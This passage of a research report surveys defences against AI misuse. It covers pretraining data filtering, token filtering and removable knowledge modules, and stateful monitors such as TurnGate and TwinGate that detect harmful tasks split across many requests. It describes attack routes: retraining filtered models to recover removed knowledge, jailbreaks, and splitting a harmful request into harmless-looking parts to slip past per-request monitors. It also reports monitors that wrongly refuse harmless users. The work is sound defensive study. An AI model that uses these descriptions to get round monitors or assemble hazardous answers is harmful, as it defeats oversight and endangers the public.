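Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200, a processor for AI work, and costs about $50. They assume that the attacker already has suitable texts and knows how to train a model.

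The texts for retraining may be the harder part for an attacker to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and they expect truly hazardous material to be even harder to collect. But that sum also paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and the papers used for retraining were already published. Filtering should protect a model longest where the missing knowledge is hard to find in print.

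A developer can also filter out material and, during the same training, repeatedly adjust the model to make it worse at predicting such material. When Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical text in *DETER*, a one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Teaching a model falsehoods worked less well. When O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers with deliberately corrupted facts, the models often scored higher on the WMDP questions, perhaps because the papers still taught them the vocabulary.

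### Reading the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions, based on the abstracts of biology papers, to test whether a filtered model can use missing knowledge that a user supplies. When the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Circuit breaking made models fail even when they were given the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

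The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them after reading the abstract. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a passage. Using twenty unfamiliar facts to plan a long piece of work is much harder, and a model not trained on the subject might do it badly.

A provider could also use this weakness by offering everyone a filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material.

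### Knowledge as the only difference

The filtered and unfiltered models have the same design, were trained on the same amount of text, and score almost the same on general tests, but the filtered model's training data contained much less about dangerous biology. This resembles the beekeeping experiment proposed earlier, except that text on the subject is removed instead of added. It shows that a model can be about as capable as another in most respects and still have much less knowledge of dangerous subjects to reveal.

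The experiment can't show whether that knowledge weakens safeguards, because none of the models had refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues also asked for each fact directly and did not try split requests. They have released the models, so other researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same refusal training and compare them on split requests. If the filtered model's combined answers were less useful for the task, the task must have depended on something the filter removed, whereas equally useful answers would mean that permitted knowledge was enough.

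These models may be too weak for a convincing result. They have no training in conversation, and even the unfiltered one lacks most of the tested facts.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards some harmless text and leaves in some dangerous text. For example, an article about growing vegetables without soil may have one sentence on salmonella, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

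To get examples of medical and non-medical tokens, the researchers first took an existing language model and found about 600 features of its activations that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They gave neighbouring tokens with weaker activations the same label, so that all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" was labelled as medical. They then trained a much smaller model on the labels and ran it over the training data, using a small fraction of the compute needed for the main training.

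There are two ways to filter the labelled tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads them, but training ignores how well it predicts them. Removal masks the loss too, but it also replaces the tokens with a blank, so the model never reads them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had more effect on larger ones. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained with removal scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and was not noticeably worse in other subjects. When it had to write its own answers, it made claims such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

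The model also took longer to retrain, needing 13 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU did. A model trained on document-filtered data needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over their post-training safeguards. The two studies used different subjects and models, but their filters also differed in strictness. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed material against mistaken removals. Document filtering probably withstands retraining only if the filter is thorough.

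For the same reason, even a small increase in the rate of labelling errors made token filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for poor labels but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

### Does ignorance make refusal harder?

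Filtering could weaken refusal training, because a model may need to know something about a dangerous subject to recognise a request about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more non-medical questions. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones.

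Rathi and Radford provide the most direct evidence so far on whether knowledge of a subject interferes with refusals about it, and the answer depends on how the knowledge was kept out. They suggest that a model trained with the material removed has an easy task, since it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They tested only plain questions, so their results don't show whether the model would also resist jailbreaks better.

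Filtering out harmful attitudes instead of facts may make a model easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text, and found it more vulnerable than its unfiltered counterpart to a jailbreak that uses examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that writing an insult or agreeing to a bad request takes no precise information, so a model can do either without having seen much similar text in training. Dangerous biology requires particular facts, which occur in relatively few documents.

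### Filtering protein models

Filtering is also a common safeguard for protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data for some of them.

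As with text, filtering had more effect on larger models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.12 on average. Predictions for other proteins stayed about the same. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. Several other families showed little or no loss.

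Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most $79 of computing time, and the necessary data are mostly public. The cost rose steeply with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Larger models also needed more retraining as a share of their original training, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank in larger language models. The two studies therefore support different forecasts of how hard filtering will be to undo in models as large as today's leading ones.

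### Knowledge in removable parameters

Filtering produces one model for everyone, so a developer who also wants an unfiltered version for vaccine researchers has to train a second model. Alternatively, the developer can let one model learn the dangerous material but confine that knowledge to parameters they can later delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a 254-million-parameter model for biology and trained it on Wikipedia. The training treated three kinds of text differently:

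- Text clearly about biology changed only the reserved parameters.
- Text clearly about something else changed only the others, with the reserved part switched off.
- Text that the labelling program was unsure about could change both.

Setting the reserved parameters to zero afterwards removed most of what the model had learned about biology. The method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology articles, which a filter would have let through. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method made training on other subjects about 6% less efficient.

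*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Training on virology text always updated the virology module but updated the general parameters only half the time. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, a single training run yields 16 versions of the model. For example, a hospital laboratory could use a version with the virology module but not the cybersecurity module, while the public could use a version without either.

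With only the virology module on, GRAM performed much like a model trained on data without the other three subjects, at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training text had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering. The researchers measured the knowledge left in a model as the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss on a subject, so a lower share means less knowledge. The share was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English, so even the 60% overstates how much knowledge of the subject remains.

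GRAM's durability is less certain. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training stages, such as refusal training, would weaken the separation between modules.

Other researchers apply the idea to models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes REX, a method for models made of many groups of parameters called "experts", only a few of which are active for each token. REX moves hazardous knowledge into newly added experts, applies the unlearning method RMU to what remains elsewhere, and removes the new experts from the public version. According to *Safin-1.5* (2026), the developer can keep updating the full model and remove the same experts before each release.

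*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in every copy of the model. The model learns to answer hazardous questions only when the provider's software has inserted a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. This accommodates legitimate use more easily, but anyone who gets around the marker can still reach the knowledge.

A capable model might also use what it still knows to work out what its developer removed. One participant in an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work responded that a model needs far more computing power to reconstruct virology within a conversation than to use virology it has already learned. The extra computation would slow an attacker down, but this is less reassuring as computing gets cheaper.

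### Narrow and wide filters

None of these methods solves the problem that someone can split a harmful request into parts that need only permitted knowledge. If a task requires ten facts and the developer has removed two specialised ones, the person has to find those two elsewhere. But if all ten are in undergraduate textbooks, a narrow filter removes none of them, and a filter wide enough to remove them would leave the model unable to help undergraduates with those subjects.

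Experiments suggest that widening a filter brings modest benefits. Shilov and colleagues compared a narrow filter, which removed only Wikipedia's biology articles, with a wide one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Relearning biology took 85 million tokens after the narrow filter and 92 million after the wide one. Maiwald and colleagues found something similar in a protein model with 650 million parameters. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, instead of just those from viruses that infect humans, took out 42 times as many entries but did only 1.6 times as much damage to the model's predictions for viral proteins.

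Narrow filters for proteins also affected mainly the virus families they removed, which means the models hadn't been able to learn about one family from neighbouring ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a small, well-defined body of knowledge. But these experiments measured how well models predict the removed material, not whether someone could assemble a harmful answer from what was left, which is how a narrow filter is most likely to fail.

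Token filtering and removable modules do less damage to related subjects, and giving trusted users a full version of the model helps some of the people who need the missing knowledge. The conflict between safety and usefulness remains for everyone else, as the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues implies. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

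One developer's filter also doesn't affect other developers' models. Someone who can't get two of the ten facts from a filtered model can ask an unfiltered one, so the protection depends partly on how many developers filter the same subjects.

### What developers say they filter

Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering harmful content had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they had checked the result.

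Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports an earlier experiment in which the company filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Anthropic also took part in the work on GRAM, but the method has not been used in any of its production models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be." Anthropic names refusal training and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as its current safeguards, but does not say whether the Claude models on sale were trained on filtered data.

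Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, which models DNA, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

### The censorship objection

A government can use the same methods to keep political facts out of a model. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that this is already happening. They cite reporting that Chinese AI companies start by removing "problematic" information from their training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords, much as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. Western models also sometimes give censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, because the public text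 they learned from had already been censored.

Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue because they consider it necessary to prevent serious harm. They call for competition among models, better audits and public education, and they want safety researchers to think more about misuse. They also rate data filtering as harder to misuse than refusal training or hidden instructions, because it requires access to the whole training process and enough money to train a model from scratch.

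That barrier protects people from small groups more than from governments, which can order a company to do the filtering. Removable modules could lower the barrier further, because a company that had confined a political subject to a separate module could switch that module off for one country without training another model.

Filtering is also harder for users to notice than refusal. When a model refuses to discuss an event, users can tell that something is off limits, but a filtered model may give a fluent, false answer, as some of Rathi and Radford's models did about medicine. Outsiders could check the removed material if it were published, but O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution. A censor could give the same reason for withholding material, so independent auditors would need to see what a developer has removed even when the public can't.

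## Can a provider recognise a task spread over many requests?

A provider can often recognise a task spread over many requests, but not reliably. Monitors published in 2026 assess requests together and catch many split tasks that an ordinary filter misses. They also raise alarms about harmless requests, and because malicious users are rare, most alarms are likely to be false. The provider must also have the related requests and some way of connecting them.

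### Why one request is too little

Dora has to deliver the cake, so she might ask Carla the same question as Ben about parking on Saturday. If both questions reached Carla as unsigned notes with identical wording, she would have to answer both or neither. Better judgement wouldn't help her, because she couldn't tell the notes apart. It would help to know that whoever wrote one of them had also asked about the kitchen's hours and the menu.

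A filter that judges each request alone can be trained to recognise the questions malicious people tend to ask, but it can't distinguish those people from everyone else who asks the same questions.

In stateful monitoring, the provider stores earlier requests or a condensed record of them, and a program picks out those that may be related to the new one. A language model, a simpler classifier or a human reviewer then judges the requests together.

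### Judging users instead of requests

Brown and colleagues measured how much information a single request gives a filter. They used a model to split two kinds of questions into pieces: questions that safeguarded models refuse, and WMDP questions that the same models answer. The filter then had to classify each piece by the kind of question it came from. They repeated the test with jailbreaks instead of split requests.

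The result is an AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a filter scores two harmful prompts 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt has the higher score in three of the four pairings of a harmful prompt with a harmless one, so the AUC is 0.75.

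Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter from Meta, scored 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on a fifth of the prompts, it scored 0.76 and 0.89, so split requests were still harder to recognise than jailbreaks. The harmless prompts in the test also came from questions on sensitive subjects, so split requests should be easier to tell apart from everyday questions about recipes or homework.

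Brown and colleagues then judged whole users. They simulated users with between 10 and 400 past prompts and stored up to 30 prompts for each, choosing those that the trained filter had scored as most suspicious. A language model read the stored prompts together and decided whether the user was malicious. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, a smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model gained more from seeing the prompts together, probably because finding a pattern takes more reasoning.

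The method takes fairly little compute, because the judge reads at most 30 prompts however long the user's history is. It depends on the provider being able to trace all of a user's requests to that user.

### Blocking the answer that completes a task

A monitor also has to decide when to step in. After Carla's first two answers, two restaurants were still possible, and the third answer, about vegetarian food, ruled out one of them. An ideal monitor would have allowed the first two answers and blocked the third.

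Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built TurnGate, a monitor for harmful tasks spread over a conversation. TurnGate reads the conversation and the model's draft answer before the user sees the draft, then either delivers the draft or replaces it with a refusal. It is meant to block the first draft that, combined with the earlier conversation, would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful task.

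The draft matters because the same question can have a revealing answer or a harmless one. If Carla had been about to say that most restaurants serve something vegetarian, there would have been no reason to stop her.

The researchers generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. Both kinds used similar technical vocabulary, so a monitor couldn't succeed by reacting to certain words. In each harmful conversation, a label marked the answer that completed the task. The researchers first trained a model with 4 billion parameters on these labels. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for blocking at exactly the right point and penalising it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

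These are the results on conversations that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations allowed | Harmful ones missed | Harmful ones blocked early | Harmful ones blocked at the right point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reading conversation and draft | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
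| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's questions | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Llama Guard also received the whole conversation and the draft, yet it missed almost every harmful case. Seeing the whole conversation is evidently not enough if the monitor hasn't learned to look for information that accumulates. The two GPT-5.2 monitors had different instructions and differed greatly in strictness, so comparing them doesn't show how much reading the draft helps.

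Reinforcement learning raised TurnGate's block rate on harmful conversations from 62% to 82%, but about two thirds of that gain came from blocking early. Early blocking does no damage when the user is malicious, but it suggests that the monitor often blocks conversations that look suspicious before the information is complete. The same behaviour would lead it to interrupt innocent users.

TurnGate blocked one in six of the harmless conversations in the test, which Shen and colleagues had chosen to resemble harmful ones. It would presumably block a much smaller share of ordinary conversations, but the test didn't include any.

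TurnGate also did much worse on a subject it hadn't trained on. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50% of the harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity. Training on cybersecurity instead of chemistry raised its miss rate in chemistry from 12% to 41%. A provider would therefore need good examples for every dangerous subject it wanted to cover.

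### Searching earlier conversations

TurnGate works within one conversation. To recognise a task spread over several, a provider has to find the related requests among all those it has stored, and a language model can't reread millions of old requests whenever a new one arrives.

Search systems solve this with embeddings. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a computer can quickly find the stored lists closest to a new one. Ordinary embedding models put texts about similar subjects close together. But parts of one task can concern quite different subjects, as Anna's party questions about cakes, car parks and helium balloons do.

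Liao and colleagues trained an embedding model with only 22 million parameters to place requests that serve the same aim close together. For each request in their test, they retrieved the ten closest others. On average, these included 76.6% of the remaining parts of the same task. The model averaged 69.1% before this training, and the best of three much larger embedding models averaged 71.9%. On a harder version of the test, the trained model averaged 64.9%.

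A separate language model then read each request along with its closest matches and judged the task behind them. On the harder version, Llama 3.1 8B as the judge recognised 49.5% of the requests from harmful tasks when it saw one match and 76.5% when it saw five. With five matches, 91% of the requests it flagged belonged to harmful tasks. The three other judges recognised between 58.5% and 74.1% with five matches, and between 86% and 95% of their flags were correct. The largest judge had the fewest false alarms and the most misses.

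Misleadingly similar requests caused more errors than the size of the collection did. Among 50,000 requests from real chatbot users, the closest match belonged to the right task 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when the researchers added requests that resembled the originals but served other aims. Mismatches matter because a judge who reads unrelated requests together may see a plan that nobody had. Liao and colleagues warn that their method could therefore block innocent users, and they present it as a tool for deciding which cases to examine, not as a complete defence.

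Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, describe a system that searches all of a provider's past traffic without using any information about who sent it. It checks each new request in two steps:

1. An unmodified embedding model looks for an earlier request with almost the same meaning. If there is one, the new request gets the same decision. This keeps common harmless questions from causing an alarm each time somebody repeats them.
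2. If there isn't one, a second embedding model looks for an earlier request that may serve the same harmful aim. Its training pulled parts of the same harmful task together and pushed harmless requests away from them. If it finds a close enough match, TwinGate blocks the new request.

In tests on aims that weren't in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of the harmful tasks, and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. When it stopped a task, it did so at the 2.65th request on average, so one or two answers had usually got through. It could process more than 1,700 requests a second on four processors, and one processor could hold about six million past requests.

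The monitor has several chances to block a harmful task, so its detection rate is not directly comparable to the 0.2% false-alarm rate, which applies to each harmless request separately. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a person who sent 100 harmless requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. TwinGate also ignores who sent each request, so it can refuse one person's request because of a question that a stranger asked.

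Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, limit such mistakes by adding a more careful check by a language model. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score, and the system groups the request with similar ones from all accounts. The language model reviews the evidence only if the request itself looks suspicious or its group contains several moderately suspicious requests. There is almost no extra delay for about 99% of traffic, because few requests need this review and the system compares each new request with a summary of each group instead of with every old request.

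The researchers hid cybersecurity exercises among ordinary conversations, most of them about programming. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, their system caught between 81% and 87% of the operations and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar rate of false alarms. At a hundred to one, the new system caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations. That is about 400 false alarms in a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations.

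The system also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't expected. People tend to use variations of the same jailbreak repeatedly, and these end up in the same group.

### The base-rate problem

Real services have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million users:

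- 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged users, or 0.9%, are malicious. A provider that banned everyone the detector flagged would ban 111 innocent users for every malicious one.

Even if the detector flagged all 100 malicious users, they would still make up only about 1% of the people it flagged. Reducing false alarms helps much more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% instead of 1%, the detector would flag about 100 harmless users along with the 90 malicious ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct.

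Another way to reduce false alarms is to check in stages, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues do. If a second check of the flagged users had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent, it would leave 81 malicious users and about 100 harmless ones flagged. The share of correct alarms would rise from 0.9% to 45%, but nine more malicious users would be missed. The second check often relies on much the same evidence, though, so a student wrongly flagged by the first may well be flagged again. Outside information, such as where the person works, would make the checks more independent.

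The base rate also explains why good results in a balanced test may not carry over to real use. In Liao and colleagues' test, 91% of one judge's flags were correct. Assuming for illustration that half the requests in that test were harmful, the judge wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and one harmful request in 10,000, only about 0.1% of its flags would be correct.

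A provider can still use a detector like this if the response to an alarm is mild. Having a stronger model read the conversation costs little, and refusing one answer annoys the user. Closing an account or telling the police requires much better evidence.

### Linking requests to people

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study split requests through mathematical analysis and experiments in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They conclude that to protect against these requests without much burden on ordinary users, a provider needs either a reliable way to link related requests or some other control, such as limits on how people can use the answers. Providers have several options, but all have drawbacks.

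Providers could verify their users' identities, as banks must. An account tied to a known person gives a monitor a more dependable history to judge. But people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, marriages and politics, and a leak of those conversations would do more damage if they had verified names attached. Some people would stop asking. Others have no accepted identity document, or live under governments that might demand the records. Even when a provider knows who a user is, it still has to work out why they are asking.

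Vetted access is a less sweeping approach. Everyone can use the model for ordinary purposes, but only approved people get detailed help in sensitive fields. A provider might approve a virologist after confirming her employer and what she works on.

Vetting can also make monitoring more accurate, because specialists with legitimate work are likely to cause many of the false alarms. Suppose they account for 9,000 of the 9,999 harmless users flagged in the example above. If the provider vets them and stops flagging them, 1,089 flagged users remain, of whom 90 are malicious. The share of correct alarms rises from 0.9% to 8%.

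Requiring credentials would disadvantage people who have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them, such as students, independent security researchers and scientists in countries where the provider cannot check credentials. It would also let a private company decide who may do certain kinds of research with its model.

Providers could also share information. When someone uses several companies' models for one project, as the operator of the deceptive dating apps did, each company has only part of the record. Companies could exchange details of accounts they have banned, which would reveal little about anyone else. But to recognise a split task in progress, they would need to compare requests from people not yet found to be malicious. That would expose private conversations to more companies, and one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major service.

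Even a provider that acts alone has to keep more data than it would otherwise need. Liao and colleagues point out that a searchable store of past requests raises questions about consent, how long to keep the data, who may look at it and who checks that they follow the rules. Some chatbots already save past conversations so that they can refer back to them, but people who agreed to that may object to having their conversations searched for signs of wrongdoing.

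### What providers say they do

Of the sources here, Anthropic gives the most specific account of monitoring for harm that single conversations don't reveal. On its Alignment Science blog, the company explains that monitoring usually relies on classifiers trained to recognise individually harmful interactions, and that these have trouble detecting harm that arises only from many interactions together. Anthropic therefore has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, giving human reviewers an overview they can use to decide which cases to examine. The summaries have the same access restrictions as the original conversations, which limits who can read them, but the model still has to process private text.

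This method works better for finding unfamiliar kinds of misuse than for stopping a particular answer in time. A summary may also leave out the detail that connects two requests.

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company tests its models on clear violations, ambiguous requests and conversations with many turns. The information Anthropic and OpenAI share with authorities and other companies is about operations they have already identified. Neither company has described a system that pools live requests.

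Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million for the previous six months in the January 2026 edition. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so they don't show how many people the company caught splitting a harmful task.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. This ratio isn't a false-alarm rate, because many people who lose an account unfairly may never appeal, and the company rules on its own decisions. It would be more useful to know what share of split tasks the company's monitoring catches in realistic tests, and what share of harmless users it flags.

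### Models that nobody monitors

All of these measures require requests to pass through a provider. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer receives no requests and has no account to verify or close and nothing to share with other companies. A developer could vet people before letting them download the model, but then the model would no longer be available to everyone, and the developer still couldn't see what people did with it.

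Monitoring can still limit what such a person gets from a safeguarded commercial model, but only if they need one. Someone whose open-weight model can do the whole task has no reason to send requests to a provider that could monitor them.
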